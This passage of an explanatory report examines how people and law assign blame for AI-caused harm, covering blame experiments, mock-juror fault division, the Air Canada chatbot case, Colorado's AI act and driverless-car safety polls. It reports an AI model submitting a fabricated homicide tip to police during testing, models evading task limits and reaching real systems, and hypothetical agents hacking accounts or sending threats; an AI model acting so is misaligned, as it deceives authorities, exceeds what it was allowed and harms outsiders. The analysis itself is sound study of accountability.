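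It is unclear how general this is. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz compared American and Japanese participants in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* and describe their blame judgements as parallel. But *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents* reports a study by Komatsu in which people judged the act equally wrong whatever kind of agent performed it. The German participants in Mayer's second experiment gave no more credit to a machine than to a human for saving the larger number. In *Innocence over utilitarianism*, which reports eight experiments with 3,752 people in total, people preferred a robot that rescued one innocent accident victim to one that rescued two people who had caused the accident. People may therefore want a robot to save the greater number only when everyone involved is equally innocent.

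### An AI agent that hacks bank accounts

The driving stories mostly concern accidents, but *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes a crime in which a user tells an AI to make money and the AI does so by hacking into bank accounts. On a 100-point scale of blame, 50 participants from Britain and the United States gave the AI an average of 78 and the user 45. They also thought the AI had contributed more to the losses than the user had and was better placed to foresee them.

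The second study, with about 160 people, varied what the AI decided for itself. When the user ordered it to hack the accounts, the user scored 87 and the AI 47. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the AI scored 74 and the user 50. The scores were almost the same when the AI also chose the goal, wanting money to increase its influence over society (73 for the AI and 49 for the user). People seem to care whether the AI chose to break the law, but not much about how ambitious it was.

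In the third study, the AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. The table combines average blame from the second and third studies.

| Who instructs whom | Instruction | Blame for the instructor | Blame for the hacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human instructs AI | Hack the accounts | 87 | 47 |
| AI instructs human | Hack the accounts | 57 | 87 |
| Human instructs AI | Make money | 50 | 74 |
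| AI instructs human | Make money | 26 | 94 |

In every position, the human got 20 to 40 points more than an AI that did the same thing. The biggest difference was between the two hackers who acted on orders. Carro and Lagnado attribute this to perceived autonomy, because a person can refuse an illegal order, while people may see an AI as a tool under its user's control. However, the researchers recruited the two groups separately, and the people who read the swapped stories were about seven years older on average, so some of the difference could come from the samples.

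The result also conflicts with the harsher judgements of machines in Franklin's crash stories. This could be because, unlike the crashes, the hacking was deliberate and always involved a human partner who could take some of the AI's blame.

The fourth study added the company that developed the AI. In the version where the user ordered the hacking, the company had learned from its own tests that the system could attack banks, and released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the version where the user asked only for money, the company had skipped the tests. People judged the company similarly in both, and thought it at least as able to foresee the harm as anyone else. Adding the company lowered the ratings of the user, especially the one who had asked only for money, even though that user had now also left the AI unsupervised. The ratings of the AI hardly changed.

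These participants easily found a human to hold responsible, but the story gave the company an obvious fault, so the result doesn't rule out a responsibility gap. To test for one, the researchers would need a story in which the developer had tested carefully and found no problems.

In the last study, the story described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user who had asked only for money scored 28 instead of 50, even though the user had done nothing different and participants were free to give everyone a high score. A lawyer may therefore be able, without disputing any facts, to make a product's user look less blameworthy by describing the product as several interacting systems.

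### Mock jurors and the AI's share

In most of these experiments, people could give every party a high rating. A jury that divides fault, however, must make the shares add up to 100 per cent, and it cannot assign any to an AI, which is not a legal person. Nguyen had 199 participants act as mock jurors to see what happens to the AI's share.

Each participant judged two of four cases, which produced 398 records. In one case, a scammer used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. In another, a man followed an AI-generated weight-loss plan he got from a friend, but it was unsafe for his kidneys. In the third, an editor put an author's confidential manuscript into an AI system, which leaked it. In the fourth, an AI deleted a business's data from a shared server. Participants first learned three tests of legal fault: whether the party had been careless, whether the harm would have happened without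 the party's conduct, and whether the party could have foreseen the harm. They then divided fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself.

Of the 190 people who passed the comprehension check in both of their cases, 69 (36 per cent) assigned some fault to the AI at least once. They blamed the AI much more often in cases where the deployer had also contributed. The AI received some fault in about 40 per cent of records for the manuscript and 37 per cent for the lost data, compared with 16 per cent for the fake kidnapping and 10 per cent for the weight-loss plan. One participant gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault for deleting business data without checking with anyone. Another gave it 35 per cent but noted that it could delete files only if its deployer's settings allowed this. People who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used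 every day were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the story.

The researchers then told all participants that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three parties. For the leaked manuscript, three participants had first assigned 10 per cent of the fault to the author, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the editor who used the system and 15 to the AI, but each reassigned the AI's share differently.

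| | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First participant | 10 | 55 | 35 |
| Second participant | 12 | 47 | 41 |
| Third participant | 25 | 30 | 45 |

The first participant gave the AI's whole share to its deployer. The second scaled up the other three shares in proportion, so the deployer's 40 out of the remaining 85 points became 47 out of 100. The third gave 15 more points to the victim and 10 more to the user, and took 10 from the deployer.

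Nguyen and colleagues call the movement of an AI's blame to its victim or user "blame leakage". Their estimate of how often it happens ranges from 27 to 73 per cent, depending on which of two baselines they use. For the higher figure, they assume that the deployer should take over the AI's whole share, as an employer does for an employee's wrong. By that standard, 71 of the 97 records that had blamed the AI showed leakage, including those of the second and third participants. For the lower figure, they assume that the other parties' shares should grow in proportion, which is how American law usually treats the share of a party that cannot pay. By that standard, 26 of the 95 records for which they could calculate leakage showed it, including the third participant's but not the second's.

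The lower figure is better evidence that people turned against the victim or the user, because it leaves out those who only scaled up their earlier answer. The higher figure is useful to someone who already believes deployers should answer for everything their systems do. Both percentages apply only to the quarter of records in which someone blamed the AI. They are equivalent to about 7 and 18 per cent of all valid records. The study had no group that divided the fault a second time without new information, so some people might have changed their answers anyway.

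### What the shares mean in money

How much compensation a victim loses from a shift in fault depends on two sets of rules, which vary between American states.

Legal rules differ on how a victim's own fault affects compensation. Under comparative negligence, the court reduces the damages by the victim's share of the fault, so a victim who bears 10 per cent of the fault for a $100,000 loss can recover $90,000. Under contributory negligence, a victim who is even slightly at fault recovers nothing. Many states have compromised by barring recovery only when the victim's share reaches a threshold, usually 50 or 51 per cent.

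The other set deals with several defendants. Under proportionate liability, also called several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect everything she is owed from any defendant who is partly at fault. If one defendant has no money, the victim bears that loss under proportionate liability, and the other defendants bear it under joint and several liability. Some states apply joint and several liability only to a defendant with a large share of the fault, such as 51 per cent.

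Suppose the leaked manuscript cost the author $100,000, the court uses comparative negligence, and the editor has no money. The three participants' verdicts would then lead to these results.

| | Author is owed | Author collects under proportionate liability | Author collects under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First participant | $90,000 | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Second participant | $88,000 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
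| Third participant | $75,000 | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Under proportionate liability, the author collects $25,000 less with the third verdict than with the first, although both participants began with the same view of the case. Joint and several liability reduces the difference to $15,000, because it protects the author from blame shifted to the editor, who has no money, but not from blame shifted to the author. Under contributory negligence, the author would collect nothing from any of the three verdicts.

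Nguyen and colleagues propose a narrow exception for generative AI. Two or more parties would be jointly and severally liable if they deployed or used an AI system without reasonable care and unintentionally caused a single, indivisible harm. A victim could collect from the deployer when the user could not pay. Nevada and Oregon generally use proportionate liability for negligence but already make exceptions of this kind for certain environmental harms. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the rule could burden small AI companies and slow innovation, but think the stronger incentive to prevent harm is worth it.

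A deployer might object that it could have to pay almost the whole loss despite doing very little wrong. Under the full form of joint liability, a defendant with 1 per cent of the fault can owe $99,000 of a $100,000 loss if the victim bears 1 per cent and the other defendant is bankrupt. Joint liability also doesn't help a victim if the jury clears the deployer. Most participants assigned the deployer no fault in the fake kidnapping and weight-loss cases, which the researchers wrote so that the deployer had not contributed to the harm. In 23 of the 97 records in which the AI had been blamed, the blame moved only to the victim, which joint liability cannot correct.

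Another objection is that jurors who know the rule might invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. To test this, the last phase of the experiment taught participants either the proportionate rules or one of the all-or-nothing rules, then had them divide the fault again while an on-screen calculator showed who would pay what. Only 10 of 258 records under an all-or-nothing rule crossed the threshold that changed the outcome, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. None of the four rules had a clear effect by itself, but together they increased the share of verdicts on the victim's side of the threshold by about 4 percentage points.

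Participants who did cross a threshold seldom mentioned the money. One raised the deployer's share from 10 to 51 per cent, the threshold that made it liable for everything. This participant justified the change by assuming that the deployer had promised to keep manuscripts safe, which the story had not mentioned. Another lowered a victim's share from 50 to 49 per cent, which restored the victim's right to compensation, and gave the same reasons as before.

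These results make it unlikely that jurors would invent fault on a large scale, but they do not rule out a modest effect. For ordinary joint and several liability, the estimated increase was 0.6 percentage points, but the data are compatible with an increase as large as about 7 points. The researchers also did not tell participants how much money any party had. Real jurors usually do not hear this either, but they can guess that a technology company is richer than an editor.

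### From written scenarios to real juries

Experiments with written scenarios work well for isolating a cause. When researchers randomly assign people to read stories that differ only in who was driving, any reliable difference in blame must come from that change. Researchers can also ask mock jurors how much of the blame belongs to the AI. Court records don't contain this information because real verdict forms have no line for the AI's share. A lawyer preparing for trial could use such results to anticipate jurors' intuitions.

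The size of an effect is much less reliable, and sometimes even its direction depends on the wording. In *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots*, people at first held a human more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. After the researchers removed phrases that described the agent's state of mind and clarified the question about responsibility, people gave both humans and robots more credit for good consequences than blame for bad ones. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reviews earlier comparisons of humans and artificial agents and also concludes that the evidence is mixed and seems to depend strongly on context.

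The experiments also give participants the facts, which jurors have to decide for themselves. A story can state that the machine failed to swerve, but in Tempe investigators had to work this out from the car's data. Jurors hear both sides' experts, see the injured person and argue with one another before reaching a verdict. Nguyen's participants worked alone and finished both cases in a median of 48 minutes.

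Online participants are also not a cross-section of the people who serve on juries. Most of these researchers recruited from paid online panels in the United States or Britain. The 360 people in Mayer's first experiment included 266 women and had an average age of 27. Her second sample was older and had more men but ranked human and machine the same way, which suggests that this finding does not depend on who took part.

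The ratings do not translate directly into verdicts. Awad's participants gave a human 73 and a machine 57, and the 57 might reflect anger at the company, a belief that the software was a cause, or some mixture of the two. The participants were not saying that the manufacturer should pay 44 per cent of the damages, which is the machine's share of the two ratings combined.

Real jurors may pay more attention to the compensation rules than Nguyen's participants did. As Nguyen and colleagues note, Eli Best and John Donohue found in 2012 that juries were less likely to put more than half the fault on the victim in places where this would bar the victim from any compensation. Those places may also differ from others in their cases or their people, so the comparison does not prove that juries adjusted their findings of fault to help victims. But a juror who has watched an injured person testify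 has a stronger motive to do so than a participant assigning percentages of fault on a screen.

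## Companies answering for software that acted on its own

An AI system is not a legal person, so someone harmed by software has to find a person or company to sue. In a small Canadian case decided in 2024, Air Canada suggested that it was not the right party to sue over what its chatbot had said.

### The airline's chatbot

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt was looking for a last-minute flight to Toronto after a grandmother's death. According to Hong and Foster, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*, the chatbot on Air Canada's website said that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare before the flight or within 90 days after it, and linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied for a partial refund six days later. Air Canada refused because it did not accept applications after the flight.

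Business Law Today reports that the airline later admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words". But the airline pointed out that the chatbot had linked to the correct page, and said it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Moffatt took a claim for $880, the difference between the fares, to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but the tribunal noted that the airline did not explain why. In a passage quoted by Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It reasoned that the chatbot, though interactive, was still part of the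 airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for the information on its website.

Comparing the chatbot to an employee would not have helped the airline either, because employers are vicariously liable for what their staff tell customers.

The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation. Lerners, a Canadian law firm, lists the five things this required: the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, its statement was inaccurate, it made the statement negligently, Moffatt relied on it, and Moffatt lost money as a result. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

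The tribunal found Air Canada at fault for not taking reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. A company that checked its chatbot's answers thoroughly could therefore still argue in a later case that it had taken enough care. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental development, because earlier cases had mostly concerned automated tools that followed a fixed program. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, told a mailing list of lawyers that a low-level tribunal had analysed the problem rather superficially. But the facts did not call for much analysis, because the airline had written the policy that its chatbot got wrong.

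### A false tip about a murder

In the second case, the software acted instead of only giving advice. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. It had seen nobody, and the page did not describe the killer.

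Anthropic had told its Claude model to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the company had ruled out purchases, logins, new accounts, entering personal data and any "destructive" submission. The instructions did not forbid submitting forms in general.

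| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds the tip in its test logs |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report |

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the date of discovery. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic contacted them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and it had never reached an investigator.

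Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers this case and others in which Claude models did things they should not have done, some of them on US government websites. Anthropic wrote that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact", and that it had notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It attributed most of the behaviour to what it calls persistence, in which a model that cannot finish a task within its limits evades a limit rather than abandoning the task. The company said it was changing its training to make this less likely. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

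The tip is better explained by the model treating a real form as an exercise than by persistence, because the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. A person with the same instructions would probably have known not to invent a witness statement in a murder case, even if no one had listed it. Anthropic meant the word "destructive" to cover many cases it had not listed, but the word could do so only if the model recognised them.

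The description of the impact is fair about the outcome, but the harm was limited largely because a spam filter stopped the tip. If the tip had reached a detective, she might have spent days looking for a nonexistent witness and raised a family's hopes.

### Foreseeing, preventing, noticing and reporting

The two cases differ most in who was able to discover that something had gone wrong.

| | The chatbot's answer | The false tip |
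|---|---|---|
| Who could have foreseen it? | Air Canada, which knew that customers would ask about fares | Anthropic, which sent a model to random pages with permission to act |
| Who could have prevented it? | Air Canada, by checking answers against its own policy | Anthropic, by blocking submissions or using copies of webpages |
| Who could have noticed it? | Moffatt, on being refused a refund | Anthropic, from its logs |
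| Who could have reported it? | Moffatt, who complained and then sued | Anthropic |

Nobody at Anthropic could have predicted that the model would pick this website and write this message, but anyone who lets a model complete tasks on random webpages can expect some of them to have forms that real people read. Anthropic had thought about similar dangers, since its list of forbidden actions included purchases. As with Matthias's lifts, the company could have prevented the harm without predicting the particular event. It may have chosen the live web because tests on copied pages are less realistic, but a technical block on submitting forms would have made the tests only slightly less realistic.

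By the end of July, Anthropic had another reason to look for such events. It had disclosed cybersecurity tests in which a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The tests involved different models, so reviewing them would not necessarily have turned up a form filled in by Haiku. They did show that a model under test could affect outsiders without the company noticing at the time, but the tip stayed in the logs for another 60 days.

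The police said that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. They also called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". This second complaint would have been reasonable even if the first had not been. An experimenter can take every sensible precaution and still cause an accident, but she then has to find out about it and warn the people affected.

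Anthropic found the tip 72 days after it was sent, and the police were called nine days later. The nine days are hard to justify, since a phone call would have been enough for the police to find and discard the tip. The 72 days are the bigger failure, because Anthropic was keeping records of what its model did, but they couldn't protect anyone until someone read them.

Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting an event that the police would probably never have discovered on their own, but that is also why its duty to report was so strong. Moffatt did not need Air Canada to disclose anything, because a customer who is refused a refund knows about it.

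### Colorado's rule for dividing fault

Anthropic built the model, deployed it and set its task, so no other company shared the responsibility. Usually more than one company is involved, and ordinary negligence, contract and product liability law determine who pays. Few statutes set out how to divide fault between the developer of an AI system and its deployer. The Colorado General Assembly passed one, *Senate Bill 26-189*, in May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

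Colorado's new AI act replaces a broader 2024 law that had met federal opposition, including a lawsuit and a critical executive order (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*, 2026). The new act covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences an important decision about someone's education, job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential public services.

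Section 6-1-1707 covers lawsuits claiming that such a decision was discriminatory under existing state law. The court must determine each developer's and deployer's share of the fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for, and only if the system materially influenced the decision. The deployer remains liable for its own acts and omissions.

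Suppose a landlord in Denver buys software that ranks applicants for flats, and the software unlawfully marks down people with disabilities. A rejected applicant wins $50,000. The court puts 70 per cent of the fault on the developer, which sold the software for this purpose without testing it for bias, and 30 per cent on the landlord, who ignored complaints. The developer's share is $35,000 and the landlord's $15,000. If the landlord had ranked applicants with a program sold only for sorting repair requests, the developer would owe nothing under this section.

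The developer might try to avoid its share by having the landlord sign a contract promising to cover it. Colorado voids such a clause where it shifts liability for a company's own part in unlawful discrimination. This limits the approach of Nguyen and colleagues, who assume that developers and deployers can settle most of these questions by contract. The rule has an exception for a developer whose system was used in a way the developer never intended, as long as it had given deployers the documentation the act requires, including the system's known risks and limitations. A developer therefore has a financial reason to pass on its warnings. The software company in the delivery robot incident had no such incentive, and it kept quiet about a fault it had found.

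The act also rules out a version of Air Canada's argument. A company cannot defend itself against a claim of discrimination, or any other legal claim, by saying that it used automated technology to make the decision.

But the act's rule on fault is narrow. It would not have applied to Moffatt, because it does not cover air fares, or to the false tip, which was not a decision about anyone's access to anything. It also would not apply to an agent that deletes a company's files or breaks into a bank account. The act also gives courts no method for measuring relative fault, so the 70 and 30 per cent in the example could as easily have been 50 and 50.

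The act also leaves open what happens if one of the companies cannot pay. It creates no new joint and several liability, but keeps whatever existing law allows. If the software developer went bankrupt and existing law did not let the applicant collect the developer's share from the landlord, she would receive $15,000 of her $50,000. She would still avoid one form of the blame leakage that Nguyen and colleagues found among mock jurors, because the section gives courts no new power to assign part of the fault to her.

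### The company's share and the user's

Colorado's rule divides fault between businesses. It does not specifically address the ordinary person who gives an agent a task, and people disagree about whether that person should bear some of the cost.

Imagine a shop owner asks a software agent to collect overdue payments. The agent sends a customer messages threatening her with arrest. She has already paid, but the owner has not updated his list. The messages cause her $10,000 in losses.

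Under strict responsibility, the company that supplies the agent would pay the whole sum, even if it had not been careless. The main argument for this is that the company can find out what went wrong inside the agent and the customer cannot. The company holds the logs, can change the software for every user at once, and can spread the cost of rare failures over all its sales. It also decided to sell a system whose choices it could not fully predict, and it profits from that decision. The European Union's new product liability rules take a similar approach to defective software. Public opinion may lean the same way. In a study by Lima and colleagues, summarised by Nguyen and colleagues, people held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines but expected developers to pay more.

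One argument for making users bear a share of the loss is that the owner knew who on the list had paid and the company did not. If the company covers every loss, he has less reason to keep accurate records, and careful shop owners will pay higher prices to cover careless ones. The company could protect itself by watching its users more closely, but many of them would not want it reading their accounts. Users also sometimes choose the harm, as when an owner tells the agent to frighten people into paying, and they then have little ground for complaint. In Carro and Lagnado's hacking experiments, participants put most of the blame on users who had ordered the crime.

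Even so, the owner is not responsible for the threats if he asked only for the money. He chose the goal and supplied the list, but the agent chose the means. A fair division would hold him responsible for contacting the wrong customer and the company responsible for what the messages said. The customer cares more about being compensated than about who pays, so the law could make the company compensate her in full and then let it recover the owner's share from him. She would have one party to sue, probably one with money, and he would still have a reason to update his list.

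A company might respond by writing terms of use so narrow that almost any failure counts as the user's misuse. Colorado's wording suggests a way to prevent this, since a use that the developer advertised counts against the developer even if the contract says otherwise. If the company's advertisements had shown the agent collecting debts, the company could not escape responsibility by forbidding debt collection deep in its terms.

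Strict responsibility would have done little about the Philadelphia tip, because the tip caused hardly any loss to compensate. It could even make such cases harder to discover. A company that has to pay for every harm it reports saves money by keeping quiet about the harms only it knows of, or by not looking for them. So strict responsibility works better alongside a separate duty to report, with a penalty for delay. A deadline that starts only when the company discovers the problem would not be enough. If Anthropic had been required to report within three days of discovery, the police would have heard six days sooner, but they could have heard in July if someone had checked the logs every week and recognised the tip.

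## How safe people expect driverless cars to be, and how that changes

Failure is harder to define for a driverless car than for a chatbot that misstates its airline's refund policy, because some crashes will happen however good the software is, and people differ over how many they would accept. Researchers began asking people for that number around the time of the Tempe crash in 2018, and the limits people gave were strict. Pollsters have also tracked the public's comfort with driverless cars and trust in them from year to year. Now that robotaxis run in several cities, pollsters can compare people who have ridden in one with people who have not.

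### Four to five times as safe

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. Each person read about either ordinary cars or self-driving ones, then rated a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, on a scale from "never accept" to "fully accept". The researchers plotted how acceptance fell as deaths became more frequent, and worked out from this what death rate a given share of people would accept from each kind of car. The acceptable rate was four to five times lower for self-driving cars than for ordinary ones.

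Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. The table compares the yearly deaths per million people that half of respondents would accept with the actual number.

| | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted from ordinary cars | 10 | 2.1 |
| Accepted from self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Actual road deaths | 85 | 188 |

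In both countries, people accepted a little over four times as many deaths from ordinary cars as from self-driving ones. But most of them rejected the current death rate on their own country's roads. "Four to five times as safe" therefore compares two sets of survey answers, neither of which is close to actual death rates. ASIS, an association of security professionals, applied the ratio to the actual worldwide rate of 17.4 deaths per 100,000 to get an acceptable rate of three to five. Half of the Korean respondents would have accepted no more than 0.22.

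Liu, Wang and Vincent also looked for the reason for the gap. They asked 292 Chinese and 273 Korean students to imagine a ride with either an average taxi driver or a self-driving car that was exactly as safe. The students trusted the car less, which statistically explained why they were less accepting of its risks. Fear did not explain this, but it helped explain why the Koreans were less willing to ride. Another 120 Koreans then read about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as human drivers. They accepted its risks as readily as the earlier group had accepted the human driver's (4.61 and 4.62 on a ten-point scale), but they were still more afraid of it (5.36 against 3.51).

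Interviewers recruited participants for the main surveys in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls, so the samples do not represent either country. People also struggle to compare very small numbers, such as one in a million and one in ten million. The finding that people want self-driving cars to be safer than human-driven ones is more reliable than the estimate that they want them to be four or five times as safe.

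### Drivers who think they are safer than average

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) tested two explanations for why people demand so much safety from driverless cars. One is that most drivers overrate their own driving and want a car that drives more safely than they think they do. The other is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine even when it performs as well as a person.

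Their first survey drew 1,745 Americans from a nationally representative panel. Half imagined that Uber and Lyft offered self-driving cars, and said how much safer than the average human driver such a car would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11 per cent would ride in one that was 10 per cent safer. The other half answered a similar question about a human Uber or Lyft driver. Everyone also estimated what percentage of accidents would be avoided if all Americans drove as they did, and the median answer was 66 per cent. People who rated their own driving more highly demanded a safer car.

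Suppose average drivers have ten crashes per million miles. A driver who believes that her habits would eliminate 66 per cent of accidents would put her own rate at 3.4. A car that is 10 per cent safer than average has nine, so by her estimate she would be more than two and a half times as likely to crash in it as when driving herself. If she is actually an average driver, the car would cut her risk by 10 per cent. Among 100,000 average drivers who together have 1,000 crashes a year, there would be 900 crashes if all of them switched to the car, but 989 if only 11 per cent did.

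Some of this self-confidence could be justified, because a few bad drivers can raise the average. If nine drivers have one crash each and a tenth has 11, the average is two, so nine of the ten are safer than average, and half of the crashes would disappear if everyone drove like them. The researchers' second survey avoids this problem by asking 896 people what share of US drivers they were safer than. Only 24 per cent of drivers can be above the 76th percentile, however uneven the crashes are, but about half of the participants placed themselves there.

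In the third study, the researchers recruited 1,925 people online and told half of them about this bias before asking the same questions. On average, participants wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79 per cent of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68 per cent. Learning about the bias lowered people's ratings of their own driving from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. It also lowered the standard they set for a human driver, but had no detectable effect on the standard for a self-driving car.

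That result weakens the first explanation. If people demanded a very safe car because they thought they were very safe drivers, they should have demanded less once they thought less of their own driving. The link in the earlier surveys may partly reflect how people use a sliding scale, since someone who tends to choose high numbers would do so on both questions. The participants were also imagining a taxi ride, where someone else would be driving anyway. Algorithm aversion has better support, because the gap of 11 percentile points appeared between randomly assigned groups that differed only in who was driving.

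How well a person drives matters even less when she is on foot. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) notes that researchers have usually asked people how risky they think the machines are, and far less often how risky they think human drivers are. It cites a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed autonomous vehicles more favourably than regular drivers did. A single figure for the level of safety the public demands hides this difference between groups.

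Polls from 2025 and 2026 used simpler questions than the earlier studies but got broadly similar results. In a survey of more than 1,000 British drivers, 73 per cent trusted their own judgement more than a self-driving car's systems (Huseyin, 2025, *Majority of UK drivers do not trust fully self-driving cars, survey shows*). In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,000 British adults which taxi they would choose if cost and convenience were equal, and 85 per cent chose one with a human driver, while 6 per cent chose a driverless one.

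hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* describes a March 2026 survey of 2,081 Americans in which 42 per cent would refuse to use a robotaxi even if it were completely safe, so they must object to something other than crashes. One possible objection is that driverless cars would eliminate jobs, which worried most Americans in a University of California San Diego analysis of survey answers from 2021 (HealthDay, 2026). Someone with that worry might well have moved Shariff's slider to 100, so the safety level people demand can include objections that safer cars would not remove.

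### Fear and trust since 2016

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring club, has surveyed US drivers about self-driving cars since 2016. Its series of surveys is the longest on the subject, and the results are shown here in percentages.

| Survey | Afraid to ride | Would trust the car |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 75 | |
| Late 2017 | 63 | |
| April 2018 | 73 | |
| 2022 | 55 | 15 |
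| January 2023 | 68 | 9 |
| 2024 | 66 | 9 |
| January 2025 | 61 | 13 |

*American drivers conflicted about self-driving cars* (Augusta Free Press) provides the starting figure for drivers' fear of driverless cars. By January 2018, that fear was beginning to wane, according to *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don't Trust Self-Driving Cars* (Korosec, 2018). The Tempe crash followed, and fear rose ten points in about half a year, according to *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (Insurance Journal, 2018). Fear was still high in 2019, and Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive engineering, thought people might be paying closer attention to incidents or might fear the unknown (Insurance Journal, 2019).

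Shariff and colleagues suggest why one death could matter so much. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2018, but no other crash received nearly as much attention as Uber's. People also react badly when something meant to protect them does harm, which psychologists call betrayal aversion. In a 2003 experiment, participants chose between two vaccines. The first had a 2 per cent chance of not working. The second had only a 1 per cent chance, but also a 0.01 per cent chance of causing the harm it was meant to prevent. Participants chose the first. If people feel the same way about cars, they will find a death caused by a driverless car harder to forgive when the company has advertised the car as a life-saver.

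The effect of the 2018 crashes seems to have worn off by 2022, when the share of respondents who were afraid was down to 55 per cent, but a year later it was back up to 68 per cent. According to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*, Brannon had not expected such a change but connected it to crashes in which drivers relied too heavily on existing technology. Those crashes involved driver assistance rather than driverless cars, but the public may not separate the two, since 22 per cent of respondents in 2023 expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive without supervision.

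The timing suggests that the crashes contributed to both rises, but AAA had no comparison group of people who had not heard of them, so it cannot show how much of either rise they caused. The latest improvement is also uncertain. F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) reports that fear fell from 66 to 61 per cent, and Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* reports that trust rose from 9 to 13 per cent. The 2025 survey covered 888 adults, with a margin of error of 4.4 points. If the 2024 sample was about the same size, the fall in fear could be chance, and the rise in trust is barely large enough to distinguish from chance. Fear can also fall without trust rising, because some drivers are unsure (26 per cent in 2025, according to KQAK's *AAA*).

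AAA's research foundation has a separate series on licensed drivers who know something about automation. Its *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that comfort with fully automated robotaxis and private cars declined over those years, while comfort with automated trains and subways grew. Drivers increasingly preferred Level 2 systems, which assist a person who stays in charge.

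### More knowledge without more confidence

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 71 per cent expected to feel little or no comfort as passengers in a driverless car, and 7 per cent expected to feel extremely or very comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). By October, Broderick (2026), in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, thought the public might be warming to the cars.

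People know more about driverless cars than they did. The market research company JD Power found that 58 per cent of US vehicle owners could correctly identify full automation in April 2026, up from 43 per cent in 2024. But its confidence index, which combines comfort with willingness to buy, was 39 out of 100 in both years (JD Power, *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled*, 2026). The index was 37 in 2023, five points lower than in 2021 (JD Power, 2023).

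This is consistent, because a person can learn what a driverless car is without learning how often it crashes. The 2,898 owners in the 2026 survey worried most about personal safety (60 per cent), how the car would handle an emergency (58 per cent) and how it would cope with bad weather or heavy traffic (51 per cent). Knowing what a driverless car is does not resolve any of these concerns. The owners' trust also depended on what was at stake. While 54 per cent had high trust in a self-driving car to pick up food, only 31 per cent had high trust in one to carry children.

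Gallup's polls show a similar split, over a longer period, between expecting driverless cars soon and believing they are safe. James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* compares October 2025 with 2018. The share of Americans who expected driverless cars to be common within five years rose from 19 to 31 per cent. But the share who thought roads would be safest with only driverless cars fell from 18 to 13 per cent, and the share who would own or lease one stayed at 19 per cent.

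### Whether riding changes people's minds

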